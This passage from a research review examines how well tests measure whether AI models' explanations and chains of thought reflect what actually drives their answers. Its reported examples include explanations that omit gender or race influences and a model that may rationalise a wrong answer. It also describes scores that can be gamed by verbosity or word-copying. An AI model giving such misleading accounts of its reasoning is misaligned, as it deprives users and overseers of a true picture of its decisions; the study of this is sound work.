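The original counterfactual test has a weakness unrelated to the model's inner workings. Siegel and colleagues point out that an NLE that repeats the whole input always passes, because it mentions the inserted word, even though it gives no information about which words mattered. The test also doesn't count changes in probability that leave the label the same. It may therefore treat an insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% as influential, but not one that raises it from 1% to 49%.

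Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) uses all insertions, including those that leave the label unchanged. It measures the effect of each one by the total variation distance (TVD), where *P* and *Q* are the model's probabilities before and after the insertion:

TVD = ½ × Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|, summed over all labels *x*

The score is the correlation between the TVD and whether the new NLE mentions the word (1 if it does, 0 if not). A faithful model should mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

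In one example, Llama 2 70B receives the premise "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" and the hypothesis "The horses are scrawny". Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the premise lowers the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raises that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, while "entailment" stays at 0.1%. The total variation distance (TVD) is ½ × (0.701 + 0.708) ≈ 0.70. The new natural language explanation (NLE), "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", includes the inserted word.

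Here are six of the insertions that Siegel and colleagues print for this model.

| Inserted word | Label changed | TVD | Mentioned in NLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "takeout" | Yes | 0.92 | Yes |
| "joyous" | Yes | 0.70 | Yes |
| "gloriously" | No | 0.21 | Yes |
| "corrupt" | No | 0.07 | No |
| "badly" | No | 0.02 | Yes |
| "prominent" | No | 0.02 | No |

The original test covers only "takeout" and "joyous", and the model passes both times. The correlation over all six is 0.55. If the NLEs had mentioned only "takeout" and "joyous", it would have been 0.97, the highest possible for these six distances. If they had mentioned every word, the correlation would be undefined because mentions would not vary, so repeating the input earns no credit.

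Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to three sizes of Llama 2, with 20 worked examples in each prompt. They replaced CoS-E with ECQA, which also contains common-sense questions but has longer human explanations. The models predicted the label before writing the NLE. In the table, "omitted" is the share of label-changing insertions missing from the NLE.

| Model | e-SNLI: omitted (%) | CCT | ECQA: omitted (%) | CCT | ComVE: omitted (%) | CCT |
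|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5 | 0.245 | 30.4 | 0.047 | 81.3 | 0.040 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.4 | 0.227 | 28.6 | 0.055 | 82.0 | 0.036 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.3 | 0.411 | 24.1 | 0.083 | 70.0 | 0.172 |

ECQA has the most faithful explanations of the three datasets by the original test, but they are almost uninformative by the CCT. The NLEs for ECQA are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not these had any effect. For the 70B model, ComVE has nearly three times as many omissions as ECQA but twice the correlation, so the two tests rank these datasets in opposite orders.

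When the 70B model explained before it predicted, its CCT rose to 0.238 on ComVE but fell to 0.304 on e-SNLI and 0.038 on ECQA. As with the T5 models, letting the model use the explanation when predicting the label did not reliably help.

### Verbosity and scale

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, extended the comparison to 75 models from 13 families. The models with published sizes ranged from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. For each dataset, they used 20,000 insertions of random adjectives and adverbs, which another model had selected as the most natural 5%.

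The phi-CCT is a simpler score that replaces the TVD with a yes-or-no record of whether the label changed. It accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT scores across datasets, models and prompts, while the original test accounted for 9%. The probabilities therefore matter less than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. The original test's main fault was ignoring the words that made no difference. Because the phi-CCT doesn't need probabilities, it is convenient for research on commercial models, whose probabilities are often unavailable.

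Correlation has a fault of its own, however, because it depends on how many insertions change the label. Let TPR be the share of influential insertions that the NLEs mention, FPR the share of other insertions that they mention, and *k* the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others. Then:

phi-CCT = √*k* × (TPR − FPR) / √[(TPR × *k* + FPR) × ((1 − TPR) × *k* + 1 − FPR)]

On ComVE, 1.4% of insertions changed the label Qwen2.5-72B predicted, so *k* is about 0.014. The example below uses that figure with two invented styles of explanation.

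| Style | TPR | FPR | phi-CCT if 50% of insertions change the label | phi-CCT if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Short | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The long style scores slightly higher when half the insertions matter, but the short style scores twice as high when few do, even though each style's explanations are the same in both columns. Siegel and colleagues saw this effect with Qwen2.5-72B, whose explanations seemed more faithful when the prompt asked for concise ones.

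To correct for it, they prompted each instruction-tuned model for explanations of five different lengths and plotted TPR against FPR for each. Their new score, F-AUROC, is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It is 0.5 if mentions contain no information about influence and 1 if some length perfectly separates influential words from the others. If one model could write in both invented styles, its F-AUROC would be about 0.84, regardless of what share of insertions changed the label.

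Within each model family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. All the measures also rose with task accuracy, F-AUROC most consistently. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had no clear benefit. It let the experimenters control the length of explanations, but tuned and untuned models of the same size often differed only in how much their explanations mentioned.

Parcalabescu and Frank found no relationship between size and self-consistency. Their study was much smaller, and many of its models could not do the tasks without examples. On e-SNLI, six of the 11 did no better than chance. If faithfulness rises with accuracy, such a comparison is unlikely to detect an effect of size. The larger study is better evidence, at least if faithfulness means mentioning influential words.

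Larger models could score higher on these tests without having more access to their own reasoning. People agree on the answers to the tasks, and a model that does well on them may base its answers on the same words a person would cite. Training on human-sounding explanations would then be enough to produce a high score. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that results on such tasks may not hold where a model has an incentive to conceal what drives its answers. They suggest testing models on tasks that can be solved only by using information the models have been told to ignore.

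Both scores share two limits with the original test. They count an explanation as mentioning a word even when it says the word is irrelevant. And because the inserted words are always adjectives or adverbs, a model trained on these scores could improve them by favouring those parts of speech.

### Changing concepts

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test models by changing information already in the question rather than inserting new words. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chooses between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When Matton and colleagues swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it preferred the other applicant, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

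To do this systematically, they had a second language model list the concepts in each question, such as the applicants' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then compared two quantities for each concept:

- **The causal effect** is how much the distribution of answers changes when the concept changes, averaged over its alternative values. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical.
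- **The explanation-implied effect** is how often the explanations present the concept as a reason for the answer, as judged by the second model.

The faithfulness of the explanations for one question is the correlation, across its concepts, between each concept's causal effect and how often the explanations cite it. Suppose gender has a causal effect of 0.40 and age and skills have effects of 0.10 each, and the explanations cite gender 0% of the time, age 67% and skills 84%. The correlation is −0.98, because the explanations leave out the most influential concept and often cite the other two.

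This approach avoids several faults of the counterfactual test. It accepts paraphrases, detects changes that leave the most likely answer the same, and gives no credit for citing every concept equally. Its results are also easier to act on, since they identify what the explanations leave out. But it depends on the second model to change one concept without affecting others and to judge correctly what an explanation cites.

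Estimating the effects requires many sampled answers for each version of a question. Matton and colleagues reduce the number needed with a statistical model that shares information between questions. They assume that concepts of the same category, such as demographic details, have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, which could make the estimate of a concept's effect less accurate in an unusual question. They also rescale the effects within each question before correlating them, so if no concept had much influence in one question, its small and unreliable differences could count as much as large ones elsewhere.

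They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old models by late 2026. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the models' explanations omitted the influence of bias, as earlier work had found, and the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations contained misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer. Siegel and colleagues describe a later study of eight leading models that found similar omissions in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The omitted influences included race, gender and religion, and less familiar ones such as an applicant's fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

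All of this work uses only inputs and outputs, so Parcalabescu and Frank's objection still applies. They classify an earlier version of Matton and colleagues' method as a test of self-consistency. But the objection is weak in the nursing example, because gender affected GPT-3.5's choice and its explanations left gender out, whatever happened inside the model.

### Changing hidden states

Activation patching uses a model's internals, and Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria have applied it to NLEs. An experimenter runs a model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and observes whether the output changes. Suppose the hypothesis mentions a blue suit in one run and a black suit in the other. If copying the activation for the colour word changes the label, that activation carried information the label depended on. The experimenter can then copy the same activation while the model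 writes its explanation.

This could distinguish between the two models in the original objection, because if the label and the explanation come from separate networks, changing activations in one has no effect on the output of the other. But an explanation can share activations with the label and still be false. For example, a model could use the same information about colour for both and still write "A blue suit is a black suit".

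Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a similar point about a newer technique, the natural language autoencoder. It turns one of a model's activations into an English description, from which a second network tries to rebuild the activation. For three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description may still be wrong about the activation's role. Similarly, an NLE that merely repeats the input can pass the input reconstruction test without explaining the model's prediction.

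Some researchers prefer checks that do not depend on the explanation. In one such check, Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and researchers found an internal feature associated with Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it should not have had this effect. This check is still limited because the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original.

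Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better test. Siegel and colleagues cite Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that uses activations to detect when a model's answer conflicts with its knowledge. Researchers later found that the method often detected features unrelated to knowledge.

### Testing the measures themselves

One way to choose between measures that disagree is to apply them to explanations known to be bad. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) describes such a check. A system that generates explanations normally receives the premise, the hypothesis and the label. The experimenter withholds all but one of these, which should make the explanations less faithful, so a good measure should give them worse scores.

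The counterfactual test might do badly on this check. A generator that receives only the hypothesis, without the premise or the label, can still pass the test by copying an inserted word from the hypothesis. The check detects only crude failures, because a generator that receives all three inputs can still produce an unfaithful explanation. It cannot show whether a measure would detect that a fluent explanation leaves out one decisive reason.

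Faithfulness measures still disagree in newer work. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two recent measures to choose which of a model's explanations to include as examples in its prompts. Across four instruction-tuned models and six benchmarks, the measures often disagreed substantially, which changed both the choice of examples and how much they helped. On average, choosing explanations by faithfulness improved performance only slightly.

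That small improvement is weak evidence against the measures, because an explanation can be faithful without being a useful example. The set-up also differs from ordinary self-explanation, because Dhaini and colleagues chose questions that the model had answered wrongly and had it explain the correct answers. Those explanations cannot describe how the model reached its wrong answers.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

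A failed output test can still be strong evidence against an explanation. In an example from the 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues, the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the hypothesis is "An older man is outdoors". Qwen2.5-72B gave neutral a probability of 99.8% and explained that the man might be sweeping inside a building. With "greyish" inserted before "building", the model gave entailment a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

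The man was sweeping the ground in both versions, and the model treated this as inconclusive the first time. The reason in the new NLE therefore cannot account for the change in prediction, and the NLE does not mention the word that caused it. A reader can see that something is missing without knowing how the model works. Failures are less clear when the NLE is incomplete or paraphrased.

A pass is usually weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose that half of all explanations are faithful, and that faithful explanations mention an influential inserted word 90% of the time and unfaithful ones 50% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) ≈ 17%, while a pass raises it only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50) ≈ 64%.

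If a model repeats most of its input, its unfaithful explanations might also mention the word 90% of the time. Either a pass or a failure would then leave the probability at 50%. Repeating the test would not help, because the model would mention nearly everything each time. Interpreting a result therefore requires knowing how often explanations mention unimportant words, which the original counterfactual test does not measure.

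## What happens when explanations are optimised for faithfulness

The studies so far compared measures by applying them to the same explanations. Researchers can also train a model to do well on one measure and check whether its score on another rises too, as it should if both measure faithfulness. If only the first score rises, the two measure different things, or the model has learned to raise that score without explaining itself more faithfully. A rise in both scores is weaker evidence than a rise in only one, because the measures may share a flaw that the training exploits.

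### Training on the diagnostic properties

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, turned three properties from the 2020 study into training objectives. Their model, built on BERT, selects whole sentences as its explanation. It reads a document together with a claim or question, gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1, and multiplies its label prediction by these scores. In ordinary training, it learns from the correct labels and from sentences that annotators marked. The three additional objectives need no annotations:

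- **Faithfulness.** The model selects sentences at random, favouring those with high scores. It then predicts the label twice, once from the selected sentences and once from the rest. The reward is the number of matches with the original prediction in the first case, minus the number of matches in the second, minus a penalty for selecting too many or too few sentences.
- **Data consistency.** The training procedure masks some random words and penalises any change in the sentence scores.
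- **Confidence indication.** A linear layer predicts the model's confidence in its label from the highest, lowest and mean sentence scores and their standard deviation. The penalty is the size of the error.

The table shows each measure before and after adding the objective that targets it. Higher is better in the first row, and lower is better in the others.

| | FEVER | MultiRC | Movie Reviews |
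|---|---|---|---|
| Label unchanged with only the explanation (%) | 85.1 → 97.4 | 81.7 → 82.3 | 94.8 → 96.6 |
| Label unchanged without the explanation (%) | 85.1 → 83.6 | 69.2 → 67.0 | 92.2 → 91.3 |
| Change in sentence scores after masking | 3.68 → 2.56 | 7.83 → 3.01 | 2.34 → 1.72 |
| Gap between the label's confidence and the top sentence score | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.12 → 0.05 |

Every measure improved, but the labels depended little on the selected sentences (second row). After training for faithfulness, removing the explanation still left 83.6% of the FEVER labels unchanged. Some documents contain several sentences that would each be enough to determine the label, and models can often guess a FEVER label without any evidence. Given only the claim, a model with ordinary training had an F1 score of 75.6, compared with 89.3 when it also had the document. If a label stays the same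 when the model is given only the selected sentences, this is therefore weak evidence that the model used them.

A model could trivially satisfy the data consistency objective by giving every sentence the same score for every text. In ordinary training, the human rationales prevent this.

Better faithfulness scores did not reliably bring better agreement with human rationales. On FEVER, explanations preserved the label 12 percentage points more often with the faithfulness objective, but the F1 score for agreement fell slightly, from 93.9 to 93.3. Agreement rose from 78.3 to 78.6 on MultiRC and from 73.8 to 74.9 on Movie Reviews. The data consistency objective raised agreement by at most 1.1 points according to the results table, but by up to 2.5 according to the paper's text.

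Without human rationales, agreement was much lower.

| Agreement with human rationales (F1) | FEVER | MultiRC | Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with human rationales | 93.9 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| Trained without them | 56.1 | 34.8 | 50.0 |
| Without them, plus the faithfulness objective | 51.6 | 24.4 | 64.6 |

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that models need human rationales to learn to make predictions for the right reasons. This conclusion is about the models' reasoning, since a faithful explanation of a model with bad reasons should differ from the annotators' rationales.

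The study does not show whether the properties support one another, because it measures each one only in the model trained for it. The objectives also change how the model predicts labels, so the improved scores are for explanations of a different model.

### Highlights as guides for written explanations

G-TEx, the method proposed in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, uses highlights to make natural language explanations (NLEs) more faithful. It has four steps:

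1. Train a T5 or BART model to predict labels only.
2. Extract the most important words, word pairs or phrase pairs from the model's attention weights.
3. Build a graph in which every token is a node and links connect the highlighted tokens.
4. Insert a graph layer three-quarters of the way through the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. Then fine-tune the model to produce both the label and a human-written explanation.

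The graph layer combines the model's representation of each token with the average representation of the tokens linked to it. If "stick" and "empty-handed" were linked, each word's representation would include information about the other.

The evaluation used the counterfactual test with random adjectives. The table gives averages over five training runs. "Omitted" is the failure rate among inputs whose label changed, and "total" is the failure rate among all inputs. Dividing "total" by "omitted" gives the approximate share of inputs whose label changed.

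| Model and guidance | e-SNLI: label changed (%) | Omitted (%) | Total (%) | ComVE: label changed (%) | Omitted (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, none | 37 | 47.7 | 17.7 | 75 | 92.4 | 69.0 |
| T5, words | 33 | 33.8 | 11.1 | 63 | 90.5 | 57.5 |
| T5, phrase pairs | 30 | 33.3 | 10.1 | 85 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| BART, none | 39 | 57.7 | 22.5 | 77 | 91.1 | 70.5 |
| BART, words | 33 | 44.7 | 14.8 | 66 | 87.9 | 58.3 |
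| BART, phrase pairs | 32 | 45.2 | 14.6 | 68 | 94.3 | 63.8 |

The paper's headline improvement is a fall of 12.18 percentage points in the total for BART with highlighted words on ComVE. Most of this fall occurred because insertions changed the label for fewer inputs, which has little to do with the explanations. The NLEs omitted the inserted words nearly as often as before. If only the omission rate had changed, the total would have fallen by about 2.5 points.

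The results on e-SNLI are more convincing. With phrase pairs, T5's total fell by 7.6 points, and the lower omission rate accounts for about 5 of those points. But on ComVE, phrase pairs made T5's total worse. The paper attributes such differences to the input format, because every ComVE input begins with the same question and links between the parts carry little information.

The highlights in G-TEx explain the label-only model from the first step, but fine-tuning may change how the model reaches its labels. The highlights also come from attention weights, which were poor at identifying the source of an answer in the later tests of context use. If a highlight misses the words that mattered, it guides the NLE towards the wrong reasons.

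### Guidance without retraining

Two later methods leave the model's weights unchanged. CLUE, from *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), explains why a model is uncertain about a claim. Suppose the claim is that a bridge opened in 1932, but one passage gives the year as 1932 and another as 1934. A useful explanation would point out this conflict rather than just say "I am 60% sure".

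CLUE first extracts phrase pairs that link the claim to the evidence or one passage to another. One variant uses a prompt with a few examples to instruct the model to discuss these pairs in its explanation. The other adds attention steering, which makes the model attend more to the selected phrases as it writes.

Sun describes a new measure for these explanations that extends the counterfactual test from changes in the label to changes in uncertainty. Uncertainty is calculated as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the possible verdicts, and the faithfulness score is the correlation between how much an inserted word changes this entropy and whether the explanation mentions the word. The measure suits explanations of uncertainty, but it can miss a complete reversal of the verdict. If an insertion changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the verdict flips but the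 entropy stays the same.

Across three language models and two fact-checking datasets, CLUE's explanations followed the model's uncertainty more faithfully than those from a prompt without the phrase pairs. People also rated them as more helpful and less redundant. The CLUE variant with attention steering was more faithful than the one with only the prompt, but people rated it less helpful. Sun suggests that explanations that closely follow the extracted phrases are harder to use because the phrases are fragments that can lack context people need.

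The measure may also contribute to this trade-off, because looking for mentions of particular words favours explanations that stay close to the wording of the input.

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yingming Wang and Pepa Atanasova have a model improve its own natural language explanations. The model answers, explains its answer, then criticises and rewrites the explanation, and it can repeat the last two steps. The feedback is either the model's own comments or a list of input words that an attribution method identifies as important. Wang and Atanasova report that the models could make their explanations more faithful this way.

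This design avoids the main problem with the G-TEx results. The model has already given its answer, so rewriting the explanation cannot lower the failure rate by making the labels more stable. But if the list of important words contains the inserted word, the model can pass the counterfactual test by copying that word into the explanation, even if it describes the word's role incorrectly. Rewriting could also help an NLE pass just by making it longer, though the correlational version of the test would detect this.

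### Contextual and parametric measures

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether gains on one measure of the faithfulness of chains of thought (CoTs) carry over to others. Their framework, FaithMATE, includes two kinds of measure.

Contextual measures leave the model's weights alone. Four of them alter the CoT:

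- **Early Answering** cuts the CoT short before it reaches the answer.
- **Adding Mistake** inserts an error, such as replacing a word with its opposite.
- **Filler Token** replaces the CoT with meaningless dots.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the CoT without changing its meaning.

The model then answers again. For the first three, the score is the fall in the probability of the original answer. If cutting the CoT short lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is 0.60. A CoT counts as more faithful when the fall is larger, because this shows that the answer depended on the reasoning. Paraphrasing should not change the answer, so its best score is 0. The fifth contextual measure, CC-SHAP, compares each input word's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the CoT.

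The parametric measure comes from Martin Tutek and others. It tries to remove the content of one reasoning step from the model's weights, a procedure called unlearning. Training pushes down the probability of the step's content words by minimising the following loss:

(2/*β*) × average of log(1 + (*p*new / *p*old)^*β*)

Here *p*old and *p*new are the probabilities of the words before and after the update, and *β* is 0.1. A second term penalises changes in the model's predictions on unrelated steps. The experimenter then checks whether the answer has changed, restores the model and repeats the procedure for the next step.

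In the original version, a CoT is faithful if unlearning at least one step changes the answer. Sun and colleagues instead score a CoT by the share of steps for which this happens, so one step out of four gives 0.25. This score is finer-grained, but adding harmless background steps lowers it even if the decisive step stays the same.

The two approaches can give different results when a fact mentioned in the CoT is also stored in the model's parameters. Deleting the sentence that mentions it may have no effect because the model can still use the stored fact. Unlearning is meant to remove the stored fact too.

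### From scores to training pairs

For each question, the model writes 40 CoTs with some randomness. One measure scores them all. The CoT with the highest score becomes the preferred example and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected example. Sun and colleagues used these examples in two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write the preferred CoTs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both members of the pair and minimises:

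−log σ(*β* × [log(*p*(preferred) / *p*₀(preferred)) − log(*p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected))])

In this formula, *p*₀ is the probability under the original model, *p* is the probability under the model being trained, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred CoT becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

The models were Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two multiple-choice datasets were OpenBookQA, which contains elementary science questions with a relevant fact, and LogiQA, which contains logic problems. Five measures served as training targets. CC-SHAP took about five minutes per example and was used only for evaluation. The parametric measure took about 20 minutes, compared with 0.04 seconds for Early Answering. Combining the three models, two datasets, five targets and two kinds of training gave 60 trained models, 12 for each target.

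### Which gains carried over

The table counts how many of the 12 models improved on each measure. Training improved the target itself in 55 of 60 cases.

| Training target | Early Answering | Adding Mistake | Filler Token | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Adding Mistake | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Filler Token | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
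| Paraphrasing | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Parametric | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of faithfulness support each other but that parametric training helps more consistently. By their count, parametric training improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 cases (85%) and contextual training improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 (83%), so the two rates barely differ.

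Their count also leaves out one parametric run, Llama with supervised fine-tuning on LogiQA, because it did so badly on the contextual measures, but it keeps the corresponding runs for the contextual targets. The table above includes the omitted run, which lowers the parametric result to 48 of 60, or 80%.

A narrower claim, limited to the four measures that alter the CoT, holds up better. Parametric training improved 36 of 48 scores on these measures (75%), while training on one of them improved the other three in 96 of 144 cases (67%). But training on Paraphrasing did almost as well as parametric training, improving 26 of 36 scores (72%). The average gain does not favour parametric training either. On LogiQA, its average gain on the four measures was 0.0174 without the bad run and about 0.0096 with it, which is lower than for any contextual target.

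In the other direction, the effect of contextual training on the parametric score varied widely. On OpenBookQA, training on Filler Token raised the parametric score by 0.040 on average, about 83% of the gain from training on the parametric score itself, while training on Adding Mistake raised it by only 0.010. The effect also varied by model. On LogiQA, contextual training lowered Gemma's parametric score in five of eight cases.

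Sun and colleagues suggest a reason for the link between parametric and contextual faithfulness. About 95% of the CoTs selected using the parametric measure were also contextually faithful, and 15 to 25% of those selected using a contextual measure were also selected using the parametric one. If the selections were made independently from 40 different CoTs, the expected overlap would be only 2.5%.

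The study lacks a control in which models train on randomly chosen pairs of their own CoTs, so some of the gains might come from the extra training rather than the choice of examples. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose after every kind of training, by about seven points on average, and Siegel and colleagues had earlier found that faithfulness scores tend to rise with accuracy. Higher accuracy cannot explain all the gains, because most faithfulness scores also rose on LogiQA, where average accuracy hardly changed.

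### Conflicts among the contextual measures

Scores on Early Answering and Filler Token usually improved together, but the two may be nearly the same test. Before training, Gemma scored 0.677 and 0.675 on LogiQA, and Llama scored 0.707 and 0.705. Both tests remove the end of the CoT, where models usually state the answer, which might account for most of the effect.

The Adding Mistake and Paraphrasing measures often conflicted. Training on Adding Mistake worsened the Paraphrasing score in eight of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA. Sun and colleagues point out that models score well on Paraphrasing when their answers stay the same, but score well on the other three measures that alter the CoT when their answers change. A faithful CoT should do well on both kinds of measure, because the answer should depend on the meaning of the reasoning and not on its wording. Training on Adding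 Mistake apparently made the models more sensitive to changes in wording as well as meaning.

The Paraphrasing score is hard to interpret because positive and negative individual scores can cancel out when averaged. If rewording raises the answer's probability by 0.3 for half the questions and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, the average is a perfect score of 0, even though every answer's probability changed.

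Sun and colleagues also tried to combine the benefits of different targets by adding up the changes that training had made to the weights. For Llama on OpenBookQA, the Early Answering score was 0.121 before training, 0.148 after training on Early Answering and 0.167 after training on Filler Token. Merging the two trained models raised it to 0.376. But the Paraphrasing score, which was −0.022 before training, moved further from 0, to −0.040. So the merged models are much more sensitive to changes in the CoT, including some that should not matter. The results do not include the merged models' accuracy.

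### What the training rewarded

To find out what had changed, Sun and colleagues read the Qwen CoTs with the largest gains on OpenBookQA. In many of them, the reasoning matched the answer better after training. One question was about which wheel would stop a car fastest. Before training, the conclusion in the CoT was that dry brake pads were best, but the model chose wet ones. After DPO, the model still chose wet pads, but the reasoning in the CoT was now that water acts as a bonding agent and increases friction. The Early Answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

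Of the 15 CoTs with large gains on several measures, four led to wrong answers. Their scores may still be right, because wrong reasoning can be faithful. But the model may instead have kept its wrong answer and learned to produce a more consistent rationalisation for it, which a test of faithfulness should detect.

In another example, the question is what shows that fur colour is inherited. The original CoT explained inheritance at the start. The new one went through all the options first, and the Early Answering score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues describe this as less rationalising after the fact. It could also mean that the model merely learned to state the decisive point later, so cutting the CoT short is more likely to remove it.

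Large parametric gains often came with little visible change, and they mostly occurred on different questions from large contextual gains. Of the 20 CoTs with the largest parametric gains, only one to three were also in the top 20 for each contextual measure. Both kinds of measure can therefore improve on average even when they respond to different examples.

### Unlearning irrelevant content

The parametric measure assumes that an answer changes because the model has lost the content of a particular step. Sun's thesis cites an objection by Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), who found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled content can also affect the scores substantially. If so, a high score may show that the model's answers are easily disturbed rather than that they depend on the stated reasoning.

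More fragile answers could also explain part of the transfer between measures. Early Answering, Adding Mistake, Filler Token and the parametric score all rate a model as more faithful if its answer changes after a disturbance, so training that made answers more fragile could improve all four without making any CoT more faithful. Paraphrasing rates a model as more faithful if its answer stays the same, and it improved in only six of 12 cases after parametric training and four of 12 after training on Adding Mistake. But fragility cannot be the whole explanation, because training on Paraphrasing improved the parametric score in 11 of 12 cases.

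One could test this by unlearning shuffled steps as well as real ones, before and after training. If training made the CoTs more faithful, the effect of unlearning real steps should grow more than the effect of unlearning shuffled ones.

Sun and colleagues do not claim to have validated any of the measures. In the thesis, Sun adds that when gains on one measure transfer to another, this cannot show which measure comes closest to genuine faithfulness. A failure to transfer is more informative, because it shows that researchers cannot substitute one measure for another.

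The results apply only to multiple-choice questions, where a changed answer is easy to detect. The parametric measure is also hard to apply to mathematics and code. Unlearning a number or a plus sign from one step may disrupt the same operation everywhere else, so a changed answer would not show that the model relied on that step.
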